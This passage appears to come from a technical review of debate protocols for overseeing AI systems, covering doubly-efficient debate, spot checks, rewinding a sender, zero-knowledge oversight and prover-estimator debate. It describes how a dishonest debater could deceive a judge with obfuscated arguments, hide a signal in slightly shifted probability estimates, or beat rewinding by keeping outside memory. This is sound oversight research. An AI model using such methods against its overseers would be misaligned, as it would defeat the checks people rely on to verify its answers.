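| 2,001 | The answer is yes | Line 2,000 | Yes |

Bob runs the procedure himself, compares the results and cites line 1,233. The judge asks one person whether study 617 has a clear flaw, the person says yes, and Bob wins. If Alice had admitted the flaw but still raised the total to 309, Bob would have cited line 1,234, and the judge would only have had to add 308 and 0.

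If the last line of Alice's transcript is wrong, at least one line doesn't follow from the lines it depends on. Bob loses whichever line he cites if her transcript is honest.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues count this as a form of cross-examination, because the judge reads selected lines instead of the whole record. They also give a version in which the judge reads everything the debaters write. That version uses the halving method that Irving and colleagues applied to problems in PSPACE, but the honest debaters only have to run a polynomial-length procedure.

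The table gives the resources needed, up to constant factors, for a procedure that takes T steps, uses S bits of memory and asks questions l bits long. The last row applies when people's answers vary, and K measures how much small changes in their answers can affect the result.

| Protocol | Each honest debater's time | Judge's time | Questions to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving the calculation | T log T | S log T | At most 1 |
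| Citing a line of the transcript | T log T | l log T | At most 1 |
| Citing a line, when answers vary | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

For a procedure with a million steps and 1,000 bits of memory, the judge in the halving version reads about 20 memory states, or 20,000 bits. In the second version, the judge reads a 20-bit line number and the few entries that line depends on. The best comparable single-prover protocol takes time proportional to S², ignoring logarithmic factors, and doesn't work for procedures that consult an oracle.

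The theorems assume that Bob predicts human answers accurately. Suppose instead that he is wrong about 1 percent of studies, while Alice knows all the answers and lies about one. He will disagree with her on about 11 lines, only one of which is a lie, and he can challenge only one line. If the disagreements all look alike to him, he will probably lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate would still work if the debaters had only approximate knowledge of human judgement.

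### When people's answers vary

People may disagree about whether a study is flawed, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider a stochastic oracle, whose probability of answering yes is fixed for each question. Alice now claims that the procedure returns yes at least two thirds of the time when run with this oracle. The debate proceeds through the transcript line by line.

1. Alice states the probability that the line is a yes, given the earlier lines. For example, she might say that 75 percent of people would find a clear flaw in study 617.
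2. Each debater gets a random number between 0 and 1 from an independent copy of the other. If the numbers are 0.62 and 0.71, they add up to 1.33, and the debaters keep the part after the decimal point, 0.33.
3. Because 0.33 is below 0.75, Alice records a yes.
4. Bob either lets the line stand or stops the debate. If he stops it, the judge puts the question to many people and compares the share who say yes with Alice's figure. She wins if the two are close enough.

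If Bob never stops the debate, the last line decides it. The shared draw prevents Alice from choosing the random outcomes herself, which she could do in the simulated epidemic. As long as one debater picks a number at random, neither can control the sum.

However, many small exaggerations can add up. For example, suppose a contract with 100 clauses passes only if one person, asked about each clause, accepts all of them. If 98 percent of people would accept any given clause, the contract passes about 13 percent of the time. If Alice says 99.9 percent for every clause, it passes about 90 percent of the time, although each of her figures is off by less than two percentage points.

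The theorem therefore depends on K, the most the final probability can change per unit change in the oracle's probabilities. For the contract, K can be as high as 100, the number of clauses. For the caffeine review, if each study has a 40 percent chance of passing, K is only about 7.5, because small errors rarely turn a clear minority into a majority. The judge needs about K² answers, so the method saves human effort only if K is well below √T.

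The constants are also large. The number of human judgements is constant in that it doesn't grow with the length of the transcript, but in the published protocol the judge asks 192 × (150K)² × ln 100 people to settle a dispute, which is about 20 million even when K is 1. The final decision is then right only 60 percent of the time, and the debaters would have to repeat the whole debate about 130 times to reach 99 percent. A tighter proof could probably lower these figures a lot, and the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked in Lean has different constants.

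### The argument that somebody has to write

Although the judge reads very little, Alice must write a complete argument that a patient enough person could in principle check in full. This protects Bob from obfuscated arguments, because he can repeat a calculation of polynomial length but could not search an argument with exponentially many steps.

In a further version, the researcher asks only whether caffeine helps, without supplying a procedure. Alice proposes a plan, justifies each step and carries it out. The judge does the same amount of work as before. But the guarantee that an honest Alice needs only polynomial time doesn't cover the time she takes to find a plan.

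Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that powerful AI systems may do calculations that can't be written out at a feasible length in a form people could check. For example, a system might recognise a promising drug from learned patterns without being able to break the judgement into steps. Doubly-efficient debate can't verify such an answer, and allowing exponentially long transcripts would bring back obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether there is a model between these two.

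The stochastic model allows for random variation in people's answers, but a debater can still exploit a mistake that people make consistently, as in the debate about primes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work despite such mistakes.

### What an honest winner can still choose

A debater who argues for the correct answer can still choose how to argue for it. Holland and colleagues study how Alice could use this freedom for another purpose in the stochastic protocol. Bob has to tolerate small discrepancies because honest probability estimates contain some error, so Alice can report slightly high figures to signal one thing and slightly low ones to signal another.

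Suppose people are evenly divided on a series of questions, an honest estimate is typically off by 0.1 percentage points, and Alice shifts each figure by 0.05 points to encode a signal. With K = 1, Bob is supposed to object only when her figure differs from his by at least a third of a point. If the errors are normally distributed, a reader who knows the code can guess the signal from one report with 69 percent accuracy. After 25 reports, accuracy exceeds 99 percent. Holland and colleagues find that the information revealed in each round grows with the square of the shift, and that the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Small shifts hardly affect Alice's chance of winning.

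Completeness and soundness concern only who wins, so they don't rule this out. Alice is in a similar position to the warehouse lawyer, who could choose among true facts, but Alice needs no extra computing power. The analysis measures how much a transcript reveals about something the judge didn't ask about, not whether the judge would notice the signal or change her mind because of it. It is therefore better evidence of a hidden channel than of manipulation.

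As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent check for errors that persist over a window of several rounds. This gives the judge more work and narrows the range of shifts that Alice can make without being caught. They don't claim that it keeps hidden information out of the transcript. Alice could presumably mix high and low figures in a pattern that only her intended reader knew. The protocol still needs a second debater, and soundness still holds even if Alice has unlimited time.

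### A judge who plays the opponent

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) shows that if Bob, the honest opponent of Alice's claim, runs in polynomial time, a polynomial-time judge doesn't need him. The judge can run Bob's program herself, pass messages between it and Alice, and accept the claim if the original judge would have. If the claim is true, an honest Alice wins because she can beat any opponent, including this program. If it is false, the program wins because it can beat any Alice. The judge therefore gets the same guarantees from an exchange with Alice alone.

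Without Bob, the judge would have to do his work as well as her own. In the caffeine debate, she would have to run the whole procedure and ask people about all 1,000 studies. A polynomial-time judge could therefore settle the same questions without an efficient Bob, but he greatly reduces the work she must do and the number of human answers she needs. In the 2018 model, the judge can't do Bob's work herself, because it may take exponential time.

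The judge can rely on Bob only if he is honest whenever Alice lies. Alice and Bob might be copies of the same AI system, and training might fail to make either of them argue for the truth. Other researchers have therefore looked for ways to keep the judge's work small without a second debater.

### Spot checks on a single sender

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no such protocol works for every procedure that consults an oracle. The caffeine example shows why. If 500 studies are sound, Alice can change the answer by lying about just one, and nobody tells the judge which one. The judge would have to ask about 950 randomly chosen studies to have a 95 percent chance of finding the lie.

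If only 400 studies are sound, Alice has to lie about at least 101 of them, and 28 random checks give a 95 percent chance of catching her. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) builds on this difference. It calls a computation ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the output. With 400 sound studies, Alice cannot reach a majority by changing only 100 of the 1,000 answers, so ε is 0.1 for this set of studies.

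Spot checks work only if Alice can't change her answers once she knows which ones the judge will check. In one of Chen and colleagues' protocols, she first sends a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of her full list of questions and answers. She then proves that she knows a list with this fingerprint that leads to the claimed result. The judge picks about 1/ε entries at random, Alice reveals them, and the judge checks her answers against the oracle. Two lists can have the same fingerprint, and an Alice with unlimited time could find such a pair, but a polynomial-time Alice can't feasibly do so if the hash function is secure.

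Chen and colleagues also give a protocol that is sound even if Alice has unlimited computing power. It uses checksums in place of the hash, along with interactive proofs that reject any list far from a valid one. The judge does more work, partly because the amount she reads grows with ε times the size of the computation. She can read less but ask more questions by treating the computation as less robust than it is. With ε = 0.001 instead of 0.1, she asks about 100 times as many questions, but this part of her reading falls to a hundredth. When later questions depend on earlier answers, the work also grows with the number of stages.

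A third protocol works without a robust computation but requires the oracle to be a low-degree polynomial, which the judge then consults only once. Chen and colleagues point out that any database can be extended to such a polynomial. But the judge asks for the polynomial's value at a random point, which usually isn't an entry in the original database, so somebody trustworthy would have to calculate it. A person can't act as this oracle, for the same reason that sum-check doesn't work with human judgement.

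Robustness is a hard condition for human judgement to meet. Chen and colleagues suggest that many tasks could meet it if several people answered each question and the majority decided. This doesn't help with the contract that fails if any of its 100 clauses is bad, and their own opening example is a legal contract in which every passage must be correct. With 15 people for each clause there are 1,500 answers, and Alice can hide a bad clause by changing eight of the 15 answers about it. The judge would have to check about 470 answers to have a 95 percent chance of finding one of the eight, whereas asking one person about every clause would take only 100 questions.

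### Rewinding the sender

Guan and colleagues replace the hash with a snapshot of the AI system's state, which a judge couldn't take of a person. The judge saves the snapshot, asks a question, restores the snapshot and asks a different question. The system can't remember the first question, so it can't adjust its second answer to fit the first.

In the caffeine example, Alice works out her transcript and encodes it with an error-correcting code, which spreads the effect of any change over many symbols. She doesn't send the encoded transcript. Instead, the judge takes a snapshot of Alice's state at this point and restores it before reading each symbol. Every question then has exactly one answer, whatever else the judge asks, so together the answers define one fixed text. A dishonest Alice is bound by that text even if she never wrote it out.

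The judge uses this text to check that Alice's transcript is internally consistent and leads to her conclusion. The judge also recovers a random selection of the human answers that Alice claims and compares them with what people say. With ε = 0.1, one run requires asking people 18 questions, and a false claim has at most a 1/3 chance of passing. Five runs require 90 questions and reduce this chance to less than half a percent.

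The method is sound against an Alice with unlimited computing power and uses no cryptography. An honest Alice's work grows only in proportion to the size of the computation. After the judge has processed the description of the procedure, the judge's remaining work depends mainly on the length of the input and output and on 1/ε.

Soundness fails if Alice can store information anywhere the judge doesn't rewind. For example, a system that can write to an outside file or send messages over the internet could keep a record of earlier questions. The judge must also control the machine completely, and the estimates of the work required don't count saving and restoring a large model.

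The table compares the single-sender protocols with debate, again leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. In the second row, d is the number of stages of questions.

| Protocol | Second debater? | Dishonest sender's limits | Oracle questions | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate, fixed answers | Yes | None | At most 1 | Bob is honest when Alice lies |
| Single sender with checksums | No | None | d/ε | Robust computation |
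| Single sender with a hashed list | No | Polynomial time | 1/ε | Robust computation |
| Single sender, polynomial oracle | No | Polynomial time | 1 | Low-degree oracle |
| Rewound sender | No | No outside memory | 1/ε | Robust computation |

Rewinding is closely related to cross-examining debaters, because a restored snapshot behaves like a copy that hasn't heard the other questions. Guan and colleagues prove that rewinding one sender is as powerful as questioning several who can't communicate. But rewinding can be much more efficient. If a judge who questions a rewound sender 80 times has at most a 1/3 chance of accepting a false claim, the standard conversion to two separate senders guarantees only a chance of at most about 99.2 percent, so she would need many repetitions to lower it.

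Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on a task based on the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits. The oracle was a classifier that takes six pixels of an image as input, and the computation ran it on many random sets of six pixels and took a majority vote. As the number of sets rose from 256 to about 67 million, the median number of oracle queries stayed between 74 and 80. At the largest size, the judge took about an eighth as long as running the computation directly, and the sender took about 60 times as long.

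The researchers chose 50 images on which the vote was fairly one-sided, and they acknowledge that a judge could have estimated the majority from about as many random sets without a sender. The same is true of the caffeine review with 400 sound studies. The experiment shows that the protocol runs and what resources it needs, but a sender is useful only when a computation does something more complicated with the answers, such as using them to choose later questions.

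### Confidential evidence and signed answers

Chiesa and colleagues were mainly interested in privacy. An employer may want to confirm an AI system's conclusion that an employee is fit to work at heights, without seeing the medical records behind a doctor's judgement. A protocol is zero-knowledge if the judge learns nothing except that the claim is true. Cryptographers know how to build such protocols for ordinary computations under standard assumptions. Chiesa and colleagues prove that no zero-knowledge protocol works for every computation that consults an oracle, even if the judge may do somewhat more work than the computation itself requires.

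The proof uses a random table in which each row represents a molecule and each column a test, with 0 for a pass. Alice claims to know a molecule that passes every test. A dishonest Alice could pick any row and behave exactly as an honest Alice would if that row were all zeros. To detect the difference, the judge has to look at the row, so she has to know which molecule it represents. Any reliable protocol therefore reveals Alice's secret molecule.

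Debate doesn't avoid this problem. If both debaters know the secret, the dishonest one can tell the judge. If only Alice knows it, the judge can play Bob's part herself, so the result for a single sender applies.

The difficulty disappears if the oracle attaches a digital signature to each answer. Alice can then prove that she has a complete set of signed answers supporting her claim, without showing the judge the questions or the answers. This works for every computation, robust or not, and needs no second debater. It relies on a secure hash function and secure signatures, so it is secure only if a dishonest Alice is limited to polynomial time. The judge must also trust whoever signs the answers, and that person sees the questions.

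Chiesa and colleagues present signed answers as another approach to scalable oversight. This approach is plausible when the oracle is a database or a program on trusted hardware, which can sign millions of answers with little computation. When the oracle is a person, signing loses the main saving of doubly-efficient debate. In the caffeine review, Alice could no longer rely on predictions of what people would say, because someone would have to reach and sign all 1,000 verdicts before she could prove anything to the judge.

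## Debates in which the opponent gives probabilities

Bob loses to an obfuscated argument because the rules require him to name the false subclaim. He may be certain that one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and still have to guess which. In 2025 Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate, which lets him express this uncertainty. They published a corrected version of the theory in July 2026. Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each one is true. Alice then picks a subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.

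### One false subclaim among ten

Suppose Alice's claim is true only if ten subclaims are all true. Exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which, as in the example about primes. Bob says that the main claim is false, that exactly one subclaim is false, and that it is equally likely to be any of the ten. He therefore gives each subclaim a 90 percent probability of being true. These statements are consistent, so Alice cannot accuse him of contradicting himself.

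She has to pick a subclaim and say that Bob's 90 percent is too low. Nine times in ten the subclaim is true and she gains 0.1 points, the amount by which Bob was off. One time in ten it is false and she loses 0.9 points, so her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

If she splits the chosen subclaim into ten more, Bob gives each of these a 1 in 100 chance of being false. She then gains only 0.01 when she picks a true one, and loses 0.99 when she picks the false one. Each further split reduces what she can gain from Bob's uncertainty about where the mistake is.

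### Rounds and rewards

A debate with d splits works as follows.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives the probability that her claim is true. Alice says whether his figure is too low, too high or about right.
2. Alice splits the claim into q subclaims. A rule that everyone knows determines the truth of the claim from the truth of the subclaims, such as "all of them must be true" or "more than half must be true".
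3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim. It can depend on the answers to the earlier ones, which is how he can say that exactly one of ten is false.
4. The judge draws answers at random from Bob's probabilities, applies the rule, and compares the result with Bob's earlier figure for the claim. On average, Alice gains the difference between the two if it is in the direction she predicted, and loses it if it is in the other direction. If she said "about right", she gains and loses nothing.
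5. Alice picks a subclaim and says in which direction Bob is wrong about it. The debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim as the claim.
6. After d splits, the judge puts the remaining claim to the human judgement oracle and compares the answer with Bob's last probability.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. The first comparison has a weight of 1/ρᵈ, the weight grows by a factor of ρ with each later one, and the comparison with human judgement has a weight of 1. Alice also gets 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ at the start if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's first probability. ρ limits how much error an argument can hide.

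### How an honest Alice is sure to gain

Suppose Alice claims that a drug works, and the rule is that it does if at least seven of twelve trials are sound and favourable. In fact eight are. To deny that the drug works, Bob has to say that at least two of those eight are unsound or unfavourable. He keeps his largest error on any one trial as small as possible by saying that two of the eight, chosen at random, fail the test, which gives each a 1/4 chance of failing. So if he is completely wrong about the drug, his probability for at least one trial must be off by at least 1/4.

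A split of the main claim into subclaims is ρ-stable if an error of at most ε in each of Bob's probabilities for the subclaims leads to an error of at most ρε in the probability they imply for the main claim, however Bob links the subclaims to each other. For the drug trials, ρ is 4.

With one split and ρ = 4, the weights are 1/16 for the start, 1/4 for the comparison between Bob's estimates, and 1 for the comparison with human judgement. The table shows Alice's average reward if she is honest and always picks the trial that Bob is most wrong about.

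| What Bob says | Start | Consistency | Human judgement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug works, and all his figures are right | 1/16 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| The drug doesn't work, but all his figures for the trials are right | 0 | 1/4 × 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| The drug doesn't work, because a random pair of the eight is bad | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0.25 |
| The drug doesn't work, but there is only a 1 in 5 chance that a random pair is bad | 0 | 1/4 × 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

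Bob incurs a penalty for his lie at whichever point he stops telling it. If he never stops, the human judgement exposes the lie. His penalty is smallest, at 1/16, if he is honest.

The same thing happens with any number of splits. Let e be Bob's error on the main claim and e′ his largest error on a subclaim. By stability, his figures for the subclaims imply an error of at most ρe′ on the main claim, so in the first comparison Alice gains at least

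(e − ρe′)/ρᵈ = e/ρᵈ − e′/ρᵈ⁻¹.

In the next comparison, Alice gains at least e′/ρᵈ⁻¹ minus a similar term for the following round. The terms cancel in pairs, and the final comparison cancels the last one, which leaves e/ρᵈ. At the start she gains (1 − e)/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, so her total is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. This is the protocol's completeness guarantee, and it holds even if Bob has unlimited computing power. It requires an argument in which every split is ρ-stable, and Alice must be able to answer every subclaim that comes up.

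### Estimates that Alice cannot tell from the truth

In the earlier cases, the sender used indistinguishability against the receiver. The lottery operator, for example, published a record that the regulator could not tell from an honest one. In prover-estimator debate, indistinguishability protects the judge. Bob only has to give probabilities that Alice cannot tell from the true ones, which he can do without finding the false subclaim. This is enough because Alice can exploit an error only if she knows its direction.

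Suppose Alice has noticed that the false subclaim is always among the first five. If Bob still gives each of the ten subclaims a 1 in 10 chance of being false, she can pick one of the last five every time and gain 0.1. But if Bob can run copies of Alice, he can use her choices to correct any error in his estimates that she exploits. In this case, he can see that she always avoids the first five, so he can raise their chance of being false to 1 in 5 each and lower the others to zero.

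Dwork and colleagues made this idea precise in 2021 under the name outcome indistinguishability. For example, a weather forecaster might say there is a 70 percent chance of rain. A test takes the day's weather data, the forecast, and either the actual weather or a random draw that comes up "rain" 70 percent of the time. The forecasts are outcome indistinguishable if no test in a given class can distinguish the actual weather from the random draw. One such test counts how often it rains when the forecast is 70 percent, so the forecaster must at least be right on average across those days.

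In the debate, let x be the claim with its subclaims, h(x) Bob's probabilities for all the possible combinations of answers, z* the true answers, and z a random draw from h(x). Bob's estimates are indistinguishable from the truth with error δ if

|E[f(x, z*, h(x))] − E[f(x, z, h(x))]| < δ

for every test f, with values between −1 and 1, that a small program could compute by consulting Alice. The averages run over the questions that might come up. This condition resembles the cryptographic one, but δ is a fixed number that Bob can lower by doing more work, and the tests only have to cover what Alice can do.

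The proof that Bob has such estimates uses online gradient descent, which repeatedly makes a small correction based on the latest error.

1. Bob starts by giving every combination of answers the same probability. For q subclaims there are 2^q combinations.
2. If some test can tell his estimates from the truth with an advantage of at least δ, he shifts his probabilities slightly towards the answers that the test associates with the truth. He then adjusts them so that they are valid probabilities again.
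3. He repeats this until no test succeeds.

He has to stop because each correction reduces the distance between his probabilities and the true ones by at least a fixed amount. This distance is the sum of the squared differences over all combinations, averaged over the questions, and it is at most 2 at the start. If each step has size δ/2^q, a correction reduces the distance by at least δ²/2^q, so he can make at most 2 × 2^q/δ² corrections. With three subclaims and δ = 0.1, that is 1,600.

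Nobody can carry out this procedure, because choosing each correction requires the true answers. The finished program doesn't need them, since it only applies a fixed list of corrections, each of which involves running Alice on the question. The proof therefore shows that a good Bob of limited size exists, but finding him is left to training.

Alice's reward in each round is itself one of the tests, so a Bob who passes all of them holds her gain in each round to about 2δ. Adding up the rounds gives the soundness guarantee. For every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who limits her average reward to

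P[Alice's answer is correct]/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η.

His program has size O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²), where n is the length of the question in bits, and it may consult Alice at every step. The guarantee needs no hardness assumption, and it holds even if Alice deliberately makes her argument unstable or her subclaims unanswerable.

Suppose honesty would earn Alice at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on every question. Then any strategy that does at least as well as honesty against the best Bob must give the correct answer with probability at least 1 − ηρᵈ⁺¹. Game theorists call this situation, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds, a Stackelberg equilibrium.

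### What the correction repaired

The original June 2025 version defined stability so that errors had to shrink from the subclaims to the main claim. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a plain-language account of that version, describes an argument in which a probability of 90 percent for each subclaim would imply, say, 95 percent for the main claim. A majority vote has this property if Bob's doubts about the subclaims are independent of each other.

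But Bob can link his doubts about the subclaims. Suppose he says there is a 10 percent chance that all the subclaims are false together. Each subclaim then has a probability of 90 percent, and so does the main claim, so the error hasn't shrunk. The original proof failed to account for this because the judge draws the answers one at a time. Nine times in ten, the first subclaim comes out true. Bob then gives every other subclaim a probability of 100 percent, and the only error Alice can point to is the 10 percent on the first. The definition relied on Bob's figures being nearly right even after an unlikely draw, but nothing in the debate required them to be.

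The definition that gives ρ = 4 for the drug trials allows for linked doubts. Under this definition, however, ρ is at least 1 for any claim that depends on its subclaims, and Alice's guaranteed reward shrinks with each split whenever ρ is greater than 1.

### When the protocol saves work

Without any protocol, Bob could check an argument by working through all of it. If each claim is split into q subclaims, and this is repeated for d levels, the argument ends in qᵈ basic claims. Doubly-efficient debate avoids asking people about most of these claims, but Alice still has to write them all out and Bob has to go through them. Prover-estimator debate is useful only if it takes less work than that.

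Soundness is useful only if η is below 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, because otherwise a dishonest Alice could earn as much as an honest one. For 95 percent accuracy, η has to be 0.05/ρᵈ⁺¹. The bound on Bob's size contains 1/η², so the bound grows in proportion to ρ^(2(d+1)).

With the twelve drug trials, ρ² is 16, so each extra split multiplies Bob's bound by more than 16 but the number of basic claims by only 12, and the theorem never guarantees a saving. In general, q must be larger than ρ² for the theorem to guarantee one. For example, with 48 trials, of which 32 are favourable, and a rule that more than half must be favourable, ρ is still 4 and the full argument grows faster than Bob's bound.

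However, more subclaims also increase the factor 2^(3q), because Bob's program keeps a separate probability for every combination of answers. For 48 subclaims this factor is about 2 × 10⁴³. With a question of 1,000 bits, 95 percent accuracy and the hidden constant set to 1, Bob's bound falls below the number of basic claims only at 118 splits, when the full argument has about 10¹⁹⁸ of them. If all the trials agree, ρ is just under 2, the best value a majority vote can give. Even then, with the best choice of q, it takes 39 splits and more than 10⁴³ basic claims for the bound to fall below the number of basic claims.

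The theorem therefore establishes that the protocol saves computation only for very large arguments, larger than any that people are likely to have. A real Bob might need much less computation than the bound suggests, because the bound covers every possible Alice. Against the argument with one false subclaim in ten, for example, Bob only has to say that each subclaim has a 10 percent chance of being false.

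The rewards for honesty are also small. With ρ = 4 and six splits, honesty guarantees Alice 1/16,384 of a point, while the last comparison alone can move her score by up to a full point in either direction. Training would have to detect this small average advantage among much larger random changes in her score.

### True arguments that fail

When a claim needs all of its subclaims to be true, ρ equals q. Suppose a contract has 100 good clauses and the judge has set ρ to 4 for a debate with one split. Bob can say that the contract is bad because one clause, chosen at random, is bad. This puts him off by only 1 percent on each clause, and an honest Alice gets 0.01. If he told the truth, she would get 1/16, or 0.0625. Bob therefore prefers to lie, and Alice gets almost as little for a true claim as for a false one.

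No rearrangement of the argument solves this. Suppose that any one of N basic questions could overturn the conclusion by itself. Bob can say that one of them, chosen at random, has the wrong answer, and his probability for each question will be off by only 1/N. His error on the main claim is then 1. That error can be at most ρᵈ times his largest error on a basic question, so ρᵈ must be at least N. For a program with a million lines, any of which could make it unsafe, ρᵈ is at least a million.

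Brown-Cohen and Irving report a theorem that any argument has a stable version if each basic judgement has enough independent evidence behind it. The theorem used the original definition of stability. Under the corrected definition, extra evidence does not help the contract, because Bob can say that a random clause and all the evidence for it are bad and still be off by only 1 percent on each piece of evidence.

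Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that the protocol fails on such arguments because they consider these arguments unreliable when the steps depend on imprecise human judgement. They compare stability to a common check in reviews of medical research, where reviewers leave out each study in turn to see whether the conclusion changes. They also point out that a lack of stability makes debate less useful without making it less safe, since it may prevent an honest Alice from earning her reward but doesn't allow a dishonest one to earn it. If Alice's average reward stays below 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, the developers know that training hasn't succeeded.

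Elizabeth Barnes, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, praised the technical work but thought it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She argued that one could always be safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty she and Christiano had described in 2020 was distinguishing obfuscated arguments from honest ones with the same structure, and she didn't think this protocol solved their examples. She also called the paper's title, which refers to avoiding obfuscation, a bit misleading. But she allowed that the honest debaters in her physics experiments might have found more stable arguments if they had looked for independent lines of evidence.

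Jacob Pfau suggested testing how often true claims have stable arguments, using questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. Only the debaters would see the proof. An honest debater would have to argue from what makes a proof natural, and Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

### What Bob needs to know about Alice and the judge

Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes both debaters have the same heuristics, as two copies of one AI system would. The proof uses this assumption whenever Bob runs Alice to correct his estimates. If Alice is a different or stronger system, Irving expects her to find arguments that Bob can't defend against. The protocol therefore removes the advantage of a sender who can compute more than the judge, but she regains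 it if she can also compute more than her opponent.

A further problem is that people make systematic mistakes. Charlie Steiner gave the example of people who rate any negatively worded claim as improbable. Alice writes the subclaims, so she can word them to make people's answers contradict each other. Bob then loses points for inconsistency if he predicts these answers, and for disagreeing with people if he keeps his probabilities consistent.

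Irving agrees that this is a serious issue. He separates two questions: whether the full argument would give a safe answer if people judged every part of it, and whether debate reproduces that answer with less work. A systematic bias can make the full argument fail even if people judge every part of it, although he thinks some protocols might tolerate certain kinds of bias.

### A first attempt at training

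In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models to play both roles. They used small models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and multiple-choice questions about long passages of text. Larger models replaced the human judgement oracle. They trained the estimator directly on the oracle's verdicts and penalised it for inaccurate probabilities. This gave it an easier task than learning only from wins and losses.

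The estimator still didn't learn to give reliable probabilities. In the main run, its accuracy stayed around 60 percent with no upward trend, and the prover barely changed from its starting model. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the last subclaim had no direct connection to the one before it, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability close to 50 percent.

Guan and Hou conclude that rewards which favour honesty in equilibrium don't automatically produce honest systems through ordinary training, and they argue that model size is not the only cause. Their experiments can't establish the second point, since all the models were small and the subclaims were often incoherent. They restricted the debates to a few splits and didn't test obfuscated arguments, and they say the results don't refute the theory. The experiments show that the Bob in the proof may be hard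 to find, even when the correct answers are available.

### Choosing a subclaim at random

The October 2026 protocol of Li and colleagues works for the same class of problems without needing Bob's probabilities. Alice says which of her subclaims are true and which are false. The protocol rejects her argument if it is too sensitive to errors, using a measure of sensitivity equivalent to the corrected ρ. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues with that one.

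Bob's random choice has to favour the subclaims that matter most. He gives each one a weight so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, and he keeps the sum of all the weights as small as possible. That sum is the sensitivity. For the twelve drug trials, he gives a weight of 1/2 to each of the eight that Alice calls favourable. Any two of these weights add up to 1, and the sensitivity is 4.

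Suppose the claim also depends on a separate safety study. Since an error about that study would overturn the conclusion by itself, it gets a weight of 1, and the sum of the weights rises to 5. Bob picks the safety study with probability 1/5 and each of the eight trials with probability 1/10. If Alice's conclusion is false, she is wrong about either the safety study or at least two trials, so Bob has at least a 1 in 5 chance of picking a false answer.

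This takes much less work than the guarantee for prover-estimator debate. With q = 12 subclaims per split, ρ = 4 and three splits, about 190 debates catch a false claim with a probability of 95 percent. The judge asks people one question per debate, so this takes about 190 questions, while checking every basic claim would take 1,728. Debate saves questions once q is noticeably larger than ρ, and q does not have to exceed ρ². The number of debates also no longer includes the factor 2^(3q).

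The new protocol's guarantee also covers each question separately. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's estimates are right only on average over the questions that might come up, so Alice could still get away with a false answer to some of them. Its proof also constructs Bob in response to a particular Alice, so he would have to keep adapting as she changed during training. In the new protocol, the same rule for choosing subclaims works against every Alice, and an honest Alice with a suitable argument wins against every Bob. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy for both, so neither has to predict what the other will do. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, but they have not tested it.

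To follow this rule, Bob only needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims. He doesn't need to know anything about drugs. The judge could therefore use a computer to play his part herself, as she could for any efficient opponent. Of the two debaters, only Alice has to be able to answer the questions.

### What instance-optimal means

Li and colleagues call their protocol instance-optimal, meaning that it is about as good as possible on every individual problem. The usual worst-case standard requires only that no other protocol does better on the hardest problems in a class, so a protocol can meet it and still be inefficient on easier ones. They base this claim of instance-optimality on their lower limit, proportional to ρᵈ, for checking an argument through a human judgement oracle.

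The drug trials show why. However a checker divides her attention among the eight favourable trials, some pair gets a quarter of it or less, because the average pair gets a quarter. A dishonest sender can put his two false answers in that pair. With more splits, he does the same inside each subclaim he falsifies, and the share of her attention on his false answers falls to 1/ρᵈ. The proof holds even if the checker can see the whole argument in advance, let each question depend on earlier answers, and rely on an honest Bob.

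The limit is on the total number of questions that Bob and the judge ask, so doubly-efficient debate doesn't contradict it. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge asks people only one question, but Bob has to work out the answers to all the others. The limit is also specific to a particular argument, so someone who found a less sensitive argument for the same claim could check it with fewer questions.

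Bob chooses at random, so he doesn't use what he knows about the subject, although he may be as capable as Alice. Li and colleagues ask whether a protocol could use his ability to solve the same problems as Alice, perhaps by exploiting the limits on what she can compute. Barnes suggested a similar aim in 2025. Some long arguments depend on every step, but the debaters understand the subject well enough that they would quickly see which part contained a flaw if there were one. Barnes hoped for a protocol that could recognise and accept these arguments while still rejecting those in which a flaw could be anywhere. Neither prover-estimator debate nor the protocol of October 2026 makes this distinction, because both measure only how the conclusion depends on the subclaims.

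## Experiments with people and language models as the weaker party

The guarantees for debate hold only if the judge applies the rules correctly, and the limit on what the lottery operator can gain holds only if the regulator knows the operator's rule and responds to it well. Researchers would find it hard to test whether real receivers behave like this using market data, because a mortgage security may be complicated for innocent reasons. They can remove those reasons in a laboratory experiment.

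### True reports that are hard to add up

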